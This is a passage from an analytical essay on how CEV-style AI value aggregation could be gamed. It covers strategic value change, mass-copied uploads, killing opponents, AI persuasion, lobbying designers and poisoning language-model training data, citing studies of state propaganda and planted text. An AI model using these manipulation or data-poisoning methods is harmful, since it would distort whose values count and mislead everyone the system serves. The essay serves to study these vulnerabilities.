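Under the essay's proposal, people would have an even stronger incentive to acquire objections. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". People need less agreement to avoid a narrower range of futures. He imagines that humanity's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks the AI should then probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but shouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake.

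A group that wants a particular future may therefore gain more by learning to abhor the main alternatives than by learning to love its own plan. If Ana's group comes to find policy B unbearable, the AI needs less agreement to rule out B than it would need to bring about A. A false objection worked in a similar way under unanimity, but here the group really does object to B.

Yudkowsky's doubts about putting these rules in the starting procedure weaken this argument somewhat. But that procedure still needs a way to combine conflicting wishes. If it gave each person one equal vote, people would gain nothing by feeling more strongly, though they could still gain by changing their rankings. It would also let a large, nearly indifferent majority override people who cared a great deal.

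### Extrapolating from the earlier self

An AI could ignore strategic changes in people's values by starting from the values each person held beforehand. It would take Ana's values from the year before she taught herself to hate B, then work out what that earlier Ana would want if she knew more and had reflected longer.

This can preserve honest learning. Suppose Ben once supported a dam but turned against it when he learned that it would flood a village. The AI can give the earlier Ben the same information, and he will change his mind again. But learning more about the policies gives the earlier Ana no reason to hate B, so her hatred disappears. The test is therefore whether the earlier person would have reached the new values by thinking and learning, without the training.

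It works less well for changes that come from experience. Someone who never wanted children may love being a parent for reasons that no information would have conveyed to her beforehand. If the AI can't predict how parenthood will change her, it will discard a sincere change. If it can predict the effects of experience and counts them, it needs another reason to exclude the effects of a year in Ana's training programme.

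The earlier Ana may also have wanted to become someone who hates B. CEV is supposed to respect who people want to be, so the AI might reach the same result without the training by following this wish. To avoid that, it would have to decide that she wanted the hatred only for its effect on the vote.

Choosing the date is also difficult. Yudkowsky published his essay in 2004, so people who took it seriously could have begun to prepare at any time since. An earlier date would fall before more of them had begun, but the evidence about their minds would be poorer. For many people, no earlier self would be suitable. The AI could hardly base an adult's values on what she wanted at six, and someone born into a strict movement may have no earlier self that its training hadn't shaped.

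### Discounting changes made for advantage

The AI could instead look for the motive behind each change, as Yudkowsky's AI does with Fred's wish to kill Steve. If it looked at Ana's history, it would find a plan to influence the vote.

A natural test is whether Ana would have changed her values even if the AI were going to ignore them. She wouldn't have, so the AI would go back to her earlier ranking. A woman who joined a religion after her brother died would have joined anyway, so her conversion would count. But many people have mixed motives. Someone might join a movement partly because she finds it convincing and partly because she wants it to win, and neither reason alone might have been enough.

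The test is harder still to apply to organised groups. Only the leaders may have a strategic motive, while each recruit converts because he trusts his friends. If the AI examines only the recruit, he passes. If it also asks whether the leaders would have recruited him without the vote in mind, he may fail, even though he did nothing dishonest and now sincerely believes what he was taught. When uncompromising values spread because they succeed, nobody has a strategic motive, so the test gives the AI no reason to discount them.

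Someone who edited their own mind to gain influence could also delete every memory of the plan, so searching their memory would not reveal it. The AI would have to look for the plan in backups or in other people's memories.

A test that looks only for value changes made to gain an advantage would also miss changes that put people at a disadvantage. Baum mentions the philosopher Iason Gabriel's discussion of poor people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less. Doing so gained them no influence, so the test would leave their modest wishes as they are. An AI that gave more weight to stronger wishes would then give them less than their earlier selves would have wanted.

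Baum's standards for judging manipulation don't settle which changes to discount. One standard is whether an action makes the system measure people's values better or worse. He points out that killing someone can be neutral by this standard if the rule counts only the living. By the same logic, Ana's change is neutral, because the AI reads her new values correctly. Baum's other standards are based on society's existing collective decisions or on an independent moral theory. What Ana did could be wrong by either, but the designers would have to choose which decisions or which theory to use.

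### Letting reflection undo the change

CEV may already contain a remedy, because it asks what people would want after further thought. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI predicts that Fred would be horrified by his wish to kill Steve if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely modified themselves, we would probably treat predictable regret after a change like a factual mistake, such as being wrong about which box holds the diamond. The AI could show the new Ana why she hates B and predict whether she would want to keep the hatred.

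On reflection, she might well give up the hatred. Most people's values support one another, and a hatred that fits with nothing else she believes could look absurd once she remembered where it came from. Reflection should therefore undo many crude changes to people's values.

But the new Ana would judge her hatred by her new values. Giving it up would help B win, and she now thinks B is worthless. A careful strategist would also adopt beliefs that support the hatred, along with a wish to protect it from doubt. Some movements already teach their members to treat doubt as temptation. Under CEV, a member of such a movement could ask the AI to leave her doubts out of its prediction, just as Fred can ask it to leave out his hatred.

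Reflection also tests how stable a value is, and the AI can learn little from that about how the value began. A sincere convert might lose her faith after five more years of thought, while a strategic convert with well-chosen beliefs might keep hers forever. The AI could push both to reflect in ways they don't want, but it would then be overruling the sincere convert too.

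## Can influence be gained by adding, removing or persuading people?

Someone who can't change her own values, or doesn't want to, can try to change the rest of the population instead. Suppose 60 million people prefer policy A, 40 million prefer B, and the AI follows the majority. Tess can make B win by adding just over 20 million people who prefer it, or by removing just over 20 million who prefer A. If she persuades people to switch, she needs only half as many, because each convert takes one vote from A and gives one to B. These methods work even if the AI reads everyone's values perfectly, because they change the actual totals.

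### A trillion copies of one man

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story posted on the forum LessWrong, is about adding people. In 2045, a villain called Dr. Evil is losing a race with the Singularity Institute to build the first AI that could control the future. The Institute will start running CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a person's brain to create an upload, a software version of their mind, but his uploads run too slowly to help him catch up. He then realises that he may not need to catch up, because if CEV gives every human equal weight and uploads count as human, he can upload himself and make a trillion copies.

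If Dr. Evil makes a trillion copies of himself and there are 8 billion other people, those people would hold 8 billion of 1,008 billion shares, or about 0.8% of the total weight. Just over 8 billion copies would be enough to win a majority vote, but a trillion would satisfy even a rule that required 99% agreement.

He has storage for only a few hundred uploads. Identical copies take up little space, because a computer can store one and record how many there are. But the AI might count identical copies as one person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The difference can be as small as remembering a different twelve-digit number, which allows a trillion copies if the numbers can start with zeros. The archive then needs to hold only one complete mind and a trillion short notes on how the copies differ from it.

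It isn't clear how many people this archive contains. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say that an exact or nearly exact copy might be a new person or the same person running in a second place. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. By that standard, a compressed file adds nothing unless someone runs it, so designers could count only minds that are running when the AI takes its reading. Dr. Evil would then need far more hardware, which might stop him but not a rich state.

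Some commenters on Dai's story doubted that the copies would help Dr. Evil. If each copy wants to rule the world himself, Dr. Evil has a trillion new rivals. But this problem disappears if he cares about how the world turns out and not about who is in charge. Another commenter suggested that extrapolation might remove his evil intentions. Others replied that designers should assume he would still be evil after reflection. That seems right, since designers can't know how reflection would change him. A sincere zealot could also copy himself to gain influence.

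### Ways to count copies

The simplest remedy is for the AI to count only people who were alive in a cut-off year, such as 2000. The commenter who raised this idea also pointed out that some groups grew faster than others between 1900 and 2000, so 1900 might seem fairer, and the same argument then favours an even earlier date. It is hard to explain why those earlier gains in influence were legitimate if Dr. Evil's is not.

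Another commenter proposed setting the cutoff at the date when someone first suggested CEV. This is easier to defend because the cutoff only has to remove a reason for adding people, not identify the fairest population in history. Yudkowsky's essay dates from May 2004, and presumably nobody had children before then to influence CEV. But in 2026 that cutoff would exclude everyone under about 22, nearly all of whom had no part in any manipulation.

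A commenter called Blueberry defended strict exclusions, but only for the first round. That round would include biological adults and leave out uploads, copies and even people conceived by IVF. The first group could add the others later, whereas ten trillion copies admitted by mistake would outvote anyone trying to remove them. This is a good reason to start with a small group. But the people left out would depend on the goodwill of those included, and Yudkowsky thinks most extrapolated people might vote to include only themselves.

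The AI could also count every human who could possibly exist. Dr. Evil would then gain nothing by making copies of himself, because they would already be counted. Dai replied that the AI would need a definition of "human" that picks out human minds from all possible minds. If designers choose one typical human and count every mind that resembles it closely enough, their choice determines the result. If they use the average of existing humans instead, Dr. Evil can shift it with his copies. Actual people would also have practically no influence, since they are a tiny fraction of possible people.

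Gunnar Zarncke, another commenter, wanted the AI to ignore deliberate changes in population. A critic, Jiro, pointed out that Rome destroyed Carthage deliberately, yet nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to the count. Zarncke answered that Rome wasn't trying to influence CEV, and that societies stop holding such old crimes against anyone. His narrower rule, based on intent to influence CEV, would exclude Dr. Evil's scheme but would not cover a case that someone else in the discussion described. In that case, a scientist who has never heard of CEV copies himself into trillions of branches to test different hypotheses. If the AI happens to take its reading while he is working, he outweighs the rest of humanity without having meant to.

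The most promising remedy is for copies to share one vote. Blueberry first considered weighting copies by their unique experience. If a person has lived for 300,000 hours and a copy differs from him by one hour, the copy counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Ten trillion such copies would count as only about 33 million people, though Blueberry thought they would be enough to overwhelm everyone else. Dr. Evil would need about 2.4 quadrillion copies to match 8 billion people, so this rule makes his plan much harder but doesn't rule it out.

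Blueberry's next idea does set a limit, by counting the first copy's wish for a tenth of the original's, the next copy's for a hundredth, and so on. However many copies Dr. Evil makes, he and they together never have more than 10/9 of his original vote. But the AI has to decide which minds count as copies. If it goes by similarity, ordinary people who agree with one another lose influence too. One commenter compared this to giving each political party one vote, whatever its size. Another warned that eccentrics would count for a great deal and whole religions for very little. Dr. Evil could also get around a similarity test by giving his copies different tastes in food and music but the same plans for the world.

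The AI could instead assign votes by ancestry, so that everyone copied from the same person shares that person's vote. Changing the copies' tastes would then gain no extra votes. But two copies who had led separate lives for a century would still have half a vote each, even if they now disagreed about everything. The rule also doesn't cover minds designed from scratch, which have no original whose vote they could share.

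### Votes for digital minds

The same problem would arise in any society that gave votes to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can multiply as fast as someone can supply the hardware, so digital minds could greatly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be more than 8 billion of them in under three years.

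They also criticise rules that adjust everyone's preferences to give each mind an equal say, such as scaling each mind's utilities from 0 to 1 and then summing them. A digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind, and anyone could gain influence cheaply by mass-producing the simplest device that qualified.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. But they don't think equal status always requires equal political power. Once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support whatever cause their makers choose, a society has to change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. It might, for instance, give less political power to illegally made copies to discourage people from making them.

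Such a law would punish the copies for what their maker did. Regulating the creation of copies avoids this, but it has drawbacks too. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among uploads, argues that giving each copy a vote would lead either to severe limits on copying or to a huge majority of copies without votes. Regulation would also have to be working everywhere before the governing AI measured people's values, since one unregulated country could host all the copies.

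People can also change the size of a group without computers, though more slowly. Baum mentions that Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and that many countries have forcibly sterilised members of particular groups. Births are less reliable than copying, because children take years to grow up and may reject their parents' values.

### Killing opponents

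Baum imagines a world with only two countries. One invests in AI research and builds a powerful AI first, while the other invests in weapons. If the AI gives standing to every living human, the second country can still make it follow only their own people's values by killing everyone in the first.

Yudkowsky hoped that counting everyone would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. It probably would, because the losers of the race would still get their share of influence. But it would also give them a way to increase that share after the race is over. How much they could gain depends on how much the wishes of the two countries' populations would differ after reflection. If both would want the same things, the attack would achieve nothing, though the attackers might not believe that.

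A rule rewards killing under three conditions:

- The AI gives no weight to the values of the dead.
- The victims' values would have moved the result away from what the killer wants.
- The killer can act before anyone stops him, and the reaction of the survivors doesn't cost him more than he gains.

CEV meets the first condition if it counts only people who exist when it starts. Rules that reward honesty can meet it too. In the earlier example of five people and a median, the person who wanted to invest 20% of the world's output could not get it by lying, but she could get it by killing the two who wanted to invest the most, because 20% would then be the median. Under unanimity, a single murder might be enough, because every objector has a veto. Giving individuals more protection against unwanted changes therefore makes each a more valuable target.

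Baum thinks laws against murder would usually deter this kind of manipulation, which would often require killing on a scale only states can manage. But he worries that states might consider it if the AI were powerful enough. They might also misjudge the consequences. Governments planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow such a war and would also harm the attacker.

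Past killings have already affected whose values an AI would count. Baum's main example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples in the Americas, who are now a small minority there but might otherwise have been a large majority. He says they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do, so an AI that counts only the living would give those concerns less weight. Baum argues that making no adjustment for this would in effect mean accepting that "might makes right".

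Violence can also keep living people from being counted. The Ku Klux Klan and other white Americans used it to stop Black Americans from voting. An AI that could read everyone's values without holding a vote would defeat this tactic, though it would not help people who were already dead.

The best protection against future killings is probably to record people's values early and keep counting the victims, so that killing them removes no votes. This works only if the records are good enough and safe from the attacker. No such records exist for older crimes, so the AI would have to estimate how many descendants the victims would have had and what those descendants would have wanted. Baum notes that even the numbers are uncertain in the Americas, because imported diseases might have killed many people without anyone intending harm.

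The AI could also take influence away from the killers. Zarncke compares this to an inheritance. He says an heir who kills another heir after the rich relative has died usually loses their share, but one who did it beforehand keeps it unless the will makes an exception. By this analogy, designers would have to write the penalty into the rule in advance, because the killing would happen before the AI took its reading. If the killer is a state, they would also have to decide whether its children and dissidents should lose their influence.

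The discussion of Dai's story covered both copying and killing 14 years before Baum described the manipulation of society's combined values as a problem that had "previously gone overlooked". One commenter pointed out that Dr. Evil could kill everyone who disagreed with him, and another worried about "gaming by genocide". Baum's description may still be fair for the academic work he reviews.

### How well can AI persuade people?

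Persuasion is legal, and AI has made skilled persuasion much cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

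| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Coaching them with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them only narrowed the gap. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

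AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

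These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

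The experiments are good evidence that AI can change opinions quickly, but weaker evidence that it can change values. Someone who learns more about a policy's effects can change her mind about it while still wanting the same things. The participants were also paid volunteers who discussed each proposal with a stranger, usually once. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

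If a governing AI read people's present opinions, the timing of the reading would matter. On these figures, a conversation just before the reading would have nearly seven times the effect of one held months earlier. If the designers announced the date, everyone with a cause would campaign as hard as possible in the final week. The AI could reduce the advantage of late campaigning by taking readings on random dates over several years. But a campaign that never stopped would still have an effect, and the groups with the most computing power could most easily sustain one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it, because they can decide which positions it will argue for.

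### When is persuasion legitimate?

An AI can't discount every opinion that someone else helped to form, because very few would be left. Baum approves of open debate and moral education because people develop their values by hearing arguments. He objects to disinformation, propaganda and forced assimilation because they favour whoever has the most money, the most power or the fewest scruples, rather than whoever has the better case.

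This suggests asking whether a method of persuasion would work equally well for a bad cause. Fabricated statistics and threats would, but a careful proof would not, because readers can check each step. The conversations in the experiments fall in between. The AI gave people reasons, and some models made more accurate claims than the humans did. But false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

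Upbringing is harder to judge. Parents who teach a child their religion and a state that "re-educates" a minority may both produce sincere believers who can't imagine thinking otherwise. Most people accept the first and condemn the second, mainly because of the force involved rather than the resulting beliefs. An AI that examined only the believers' present minds might not be able to tell the two groups apart. Bostrom and Shulman think societies may need to deliberately protect the conditions for reflection, because AI-driven propaganda and cultural trends could wear down important values.

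### Would extrapolation filter it out?

CEV may deal with much of this problem. Baum himself suggests that manipulating people's values, which affects systems that measure what people want now, might not affect a system that uses extrapolated values.

Suppose Sam switches from policy A to policy B because a chatbot tells him that A would bankrupt his town. If the claim is false, an AI that predicts what Sam would want if he knew more will correct the mistake and count him as a supporter of A. If the claim is true, the AI would have counted him as a supporter of B even if he had never talked to the chatbot. Either way, the conversation doesn't affect the result. A persuader who told only the truth but left out the other side wouldn't affect it either. Perfect extrapolation would make honest argument as useless for gaining influence as lying, because the AI would already have considered every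 argument.

This covers persuasion that changes factual beliefs, which seems to be mainly how AI persuaded people in the policy experiments. But someone can also change whom Sam trusts, what disgusts him or what kind of person he hopes to become. More information may not undo these changes, and CEV guides the extrapolation by who people want to be. Extrapolating from an earlier version of Sam could help, as with people who change their own values, but not if the persuasion began in childhood.

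CEV also predicts how people would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together". A movement that had won over most of humanity before the reading might win over others within the prediction, because they would meet its members everywhere. Dr. Evil's copies could have the same effect, since they would make up over 99% of the people everyone else was growing up with.

A group that expected the AI to use extrapolated values would therefore gain little from false advertising just before the AI read people's values. It would gain more by running schools and youth clubs for decades beforehand, teaching children whom to trust and what to admire before they formed other values that reflection could restore.

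## Can the extrapolation procedure be lobbied or misled?

Influencing the people who design an AI could be a much quicker way to shape it than running schools and youth clubs for decades, because someone has to decide how the extrapolation will work before the AI can read anyone's values.

### Settings that someone has to choose

Yudkowsky's essay leaves designers with at least four choices about the extrapolation:

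- How much knowledge and reflection should the AI add? It could predict what people would want after a week's thought or after fifty years. Yudkowsky favours a medium distance, and would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to go further.
- In what order should it add them? The predicted people could learn the facts before they talk to one another, or afterwards.
- What should it do when the predictions diverge? A person's later values may depend on a decision she hasn't made yet. The AI could follow the likeliest path, average over all of them, or do as Yudkowsky suggests and keep options open until she decides.
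- How much agreement should it require before it acts?

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a hundred people disagree about a treatment that erases painful memories. Forty want the AI to provide it, 25 want the AI to forbid it, and 35 have no view. Fifteen of the supporters would oppose it if they knew its side effects. The 35 with no view would still have none after learning the facts, but after a discussion they would join whichever side was larger.

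| Stage | Support | Oppose | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| After facts only | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| After facts, then discussion | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| After discussion only | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| After discussion, then facts | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The opponents win by 75 to 25 if facts come first, and the supporters win by 60 to 40 if discussion comes first. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the 35 have already joined the larger side. A designer could defend putting facts first because informed people have better discussions, or putting discussion first because it helps people learn which facts matter to them.

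The required level of agreement also matters. If discussion comes first and the AI needs a two-thirds majority to act, 60% agreement is not enough, and the result depends on whether the treatment is available by default.

If facts come first, the supporters could still win by permanently converting eight opponents before the discussion, which would put them ahead by 33 to 32. In a population of eight billion, that would mean converting 640 million people. Persuading the designers to put discussion first would also make the supporters win, and the AI would still read everyone's present values correctly.

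### Good options and bad reasons

Baum points out that designers who want a particular result could list the ethically defensible rules, predict where each would lead, and pick the one that suits them, though that would not be a defensible reason to choose it. For example, someone who wants the memory treatment could argue that discussion should come first without mentioning the treatment.

One of Baum's examples from democracy is the dispute over statehood for the District of Columbia, in which American parties have taken the side that would help them win elections, as they did earlier over Alaska and Hawaii. He also worries that designers could point to a biased procedure as proof that they are acting ethically, much as authoritarian governments use sham elections. Private developers might be no better than states, since a company could choose the settings best for its shareholders.

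Yudkowsky saw this danger in his own position. He would call it gerrymandering if programmers searched acceptable procedures for one that suited them. He would still allow them about three tries in case the first predicted result was terrible. He equates this to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If each acceptable procedure has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving the programmers what they privately want, the chance that at least one of three does so is 27%. With sixteen procedures, which Yudkowsky thinks is far too many, the chance is 81%.

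He would also let the AI look for a procedure that produces agreement, as long as it varies only the distance and tries just two orders. It must accept the first result with enough agreement, whatever people agree on. These limits reduce the room for bias but don't remove it. If 55% agreement is enough, the decision on the memory treatment depends on which order the AI tries first.

### The democratic imposition problem

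Designers could not fully avoid this responsibility by letting the public choose the settings, because they would first have to decide who can vote. Similarly, an AI needs a list of people before it can ask society who should have standing. Baum credits Mahendra Prasad with naming this the "democratic imposition problem". Someone has to impose some values to set up a democratic process, even though the process is supposed to be legitimate because nobody imposed its results.

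Yudkowsky faced a version of this problem when a libertarian reader objected that CEV could coerce individuals. The reader preferred an AI that extrapolates each person separately and leaves everyone in charge of themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would also impose a moral choice on humanity, and that the choice would be hard to undo. People who decide together can vote to separate, but an AI that follows each person's wishes separately has no way to redesign the rules between them. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong.

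Choosing the starting point that is easier to leave is a sensible tie-breaker, but it doesn't make that starting point neutral, because a majority that benefits from coercion might never vote to leave.

### Avoiding a fight over the start

One of Yudkowsky's goals for CEV is to avoid giving people today a motive to fight over the starting procedure. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky will delete other people's names from any advice they give before reading it, so they can't tell him to give the world to them instead and can only recommend a general policy. He applies a similar test to himself by asking what he would tell programmers whose values he rejects, and then following that advice.

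This test rules out crude favouritism, but people can still recommend settings that favour them without naming them, such as "discussion first" or, for the al-Qaeda programmers in the essay, a longer extrapolation. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether well-meaning projects would have anything left to fight over, and suggests that as long as they don't know either, they can agree not to care. But a project with an AI good enough to run rough extrapolations could find out which settings favour it, and would then have a reason to care.

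In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Bill Hibbard (2005), an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, read the essay as advice to ignore political disputes over AI design, on the grounds that designers with good and evil intentions are equally likely to build a harmful AI. He doubted that the Singularity Institute could build the first true AI before Google, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He also pointed out that if CEV found no agreement and shut itself down, other groups could still build a powerful AI by other means.

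Hibbard's reading is not entirely fair, because proposing a procedure that rivals could all accept is a kind of politics. But he is right that people still have to put a fair procedure into practice. Yudkowsky asks whether projects would have anything to fight over only after excluding everyone who just wants to take over the world, and they are the people most likely to fight. Hibbard's historical example is weaker. He says the government used such threats against George Davida, a professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977, but adds that it later more or less gave up suppressing encryption research.

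### Would rewriting remove a bias?

Because CEV may rewrite itself, a biased starting point might not matter in the end. Yudkowsky says different starting points might all lead to essentially the same final procedure, or to different ones that are each best by their own standards. He would accept the second outcome as long as humanity ended up somewhere good to live.

Suppose the AI asks the predicted people how much agreement future changes to the procedure should need. If 55% prefer a simple majority and 45% prefer two thirds, whichever rule the procedure starts with stays in place, because 55% is enough to keep a simple-majority rule but too few to replace a two-thirds rule. If 80% prefer a simple majority, the procedure ends up with that rule from either start. Letting the predicted people rewrite the procedure therefore removes a bias only if enough of them reject it to meet the standard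 the biased procedure sets. A lobbyist would do best to push for settings on which people would stay divided.

The result also depends on whether people judge a procedure by its outcome or on principle. In the memory example, putting discussion first leaves 60 supporters of the treatment, who will keep that order if they judge it by its outcome. The 75 opponents produced by the other order will likewise keep theirs. But if most people believe on principle that facts should come first, they will switch to that order even if the procedure starts with discussion. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could predict what humane philosophers would think of the possible procedures, which might encourage principled judgment. The AI would still have to finish rewriting the procedure before doing anything permanent, such as erasing people's memories.

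Yudkowsky accepts that programmers' choices may have huge effects, but notes that a bird chirping outside their window may too. This is a reason not to demand a starting point free of all accidental influence. It is less reassuring about lobbying, because lobbyists push deliberately in a direction they choose.

### Changing what the AI reads

People can also mislead an AI by changing the evidence it learns from, which doesn't require changing its settings. Labellers can give false feedback, and anyone can publish misleading text on the internet, where developers get enormous amounts of training data for language models.

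The best evidence that published text can change a model's political answers comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset and found that 1.64% of the documents closely matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained a small language model further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the language and subject alone don't explain the result.

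Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report on the paper's companion website that nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also portrayed governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons can't prove the cause, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models learned from. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than older ones did.

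Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional but gives states a reason to try it on purpose. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that text planted on public websites could survive the filters developers use. They also trained models, all tiny by current standards, on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to favour that company. Later training to follow instructions weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while one about eleven times as large kept less than 15%.

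A Russian network may already be trying to influence AI models by flooding their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, reports that the Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently for this purpose rather than to reach human readers. However, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims and found little evidence that such flooding works. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025).

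Alyukov and colleagues suggest that chatbots cite these sites when few reliable sources cover a topic, a gap known as a data void. A state could still manipulate chatbots by finding such gaps and filling them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so. The study by Alyukov and colleagues was also small and looked for particular false claims, so it could miss the gradual change in tone that Waight and colleagues measured.

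People inside a company can influence its model much more directly, without planting millions of articles. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to the response software of its chatbot, Grok, that had steered it towards a specific political topic.

### From chatbots to predicted values

An AI that predicts what people would want on reflection differs from a chatbot that repeats propaganda. A capable AI could notice that a million articles came from one source and test many factual claims itself. If it read people's brains, it would also depend less on what others had written about them.

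But the AI still has to supply the facts when it predicts what people would want if they "knew more". Suppose planted studies convince it that the memory treatment has no side effects. In its predictions, the 15 supporters who would have changed their minds no longer do. Even with facts first, supporters then lead by 40 to 25 before the discussion and by 75 to 25 after it. The planted studies have reversed the result without misleading any human. The AI's false belief distorts its predictions about everyone at once, so a manipulator doesn't need to convince the public one person at a time.

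The AI would also need to learn how people change their minds, and censorship could distort the evidence. If a state suppresses what its critics write, the surviving record may suggest that people rarely turn against their government after years of thought. The AI could check a prediction about a drug's side effects against known results, but it has no known answers for what people would think after years of reflection. An insider's distortion of these predictions would also be harder to notice than distortion of a chatbot's answers, because users can see when a chatbot keeps returning to one topic.

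Filtering the training data protects the AI, but people can also lobby over what gets filtered. *TildeOpen LLM* left out websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian text by topic because of concerns about hate speech against LGBT people and justifications of military aggression. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but an AI that is supposed to count everyone's values has to know what people with repugnant views want, even if it ends up overruling them. It would do better to keep such text as evidence of what people say, without treating it as evidence about the world.

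### Protecting the procedure

Lobbying would be much harder if designers settled the procedure before anyone knew whom it favoured. When they have no reason to prefer one option over another, they could choose at random. Yudkowsky offers to roll dice for the AI program's initial random numbers, and designers could do the same for the order in which the procedure introduces facts and discussion. But they also need to know that the procedure works, and testing it on real people's values reveals whom it favours. They could test it on invented populations instead, but they might miss problems that only real people would cause.

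Another possibility is to let one person, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, see the real result that the AI predicts. The judge can only approve it or stop it. He thinks programmers should be able to stop the process but not steer it. However, if the programmers try a new procedure after every refusal, the judge can steer the outcome by refusing until she gets a result she likes. The limit on the number of tries therefore matters as much as the choice of judge. Everyone with a stake in the result would also want to influence her.

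Public rules let outsiders challenge a designer's reasons. If the plan puts discussion first, critics can ask why and work out who benefits. But movements can also learn from the rules which values to train into their members. Designers could reduce this risk by publishing the procedure after they record people's values but before the AI acts on it.

Randomly chosen panels could take the choice away from designers. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends the theory of voting to cases where a sample represents a whole population. If 60% of people would prefer one setting, a random panel of only 1,000 will almost certainly have a majority for it. Lobbyists can't bribe the members before anyone knows who they are, but afterwards 1,000 people are far easier to bribe or persuade than eight billion. The panel should therefore decide quickly and, if possible, anonymously. Someone still has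 to choose whom to draw from and what to tell the members, so panels reduce the democratic imposition problem but don't solve it.

Outside auditors could check that designers built what they promised, but this is difficult when the AI has learned its rule from data. An and Du report that researchers can so far prove only in restricted settings that learned auctions reward honesty. Designers can instead build some guarantees into the system, for instance by using a network that cannot treat people differently because of who they are. But an audit can't reveal whether a designer chose a defensible setting for a good reason or a bad one, because the setting looks the same either way.

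Auditors could avoid this problem by running the extrapolation under every defensible setting and letting the AI act only where the results agree. Designers would then gain nothing by picking one defensible setting over another. In the memory example the two orders disagree, so the AI would take no action on the treatment. The drawback is that the AI might do very little. Someone who wanted to block a decision could also lobby to have one more setting accepted as defensible, which would work like a veto.

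### A standard from outside

Baum's conclusion that designers need an outside ethical standard is clearest in a dictatorship. If someone there kills people to influence an AI that counts only the living, the AI still measures the survivors' values correctly, and the killer breaks no democratically made law. Designers therefore need a standard other than accurate measurement or democratic law to say that the killing is wrong.

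Designers could try to avoid this by checking what all the defensible procedures have in common. Perhaps killing people to gain influence would be wrong under all of them. But the designers would first have to exclude procedures that count only their friends, which is also an ethical judgment. Baum's conclusion therefore seems right, although the outside standard could be a short list of prohibitions instead of a complete moral theory.

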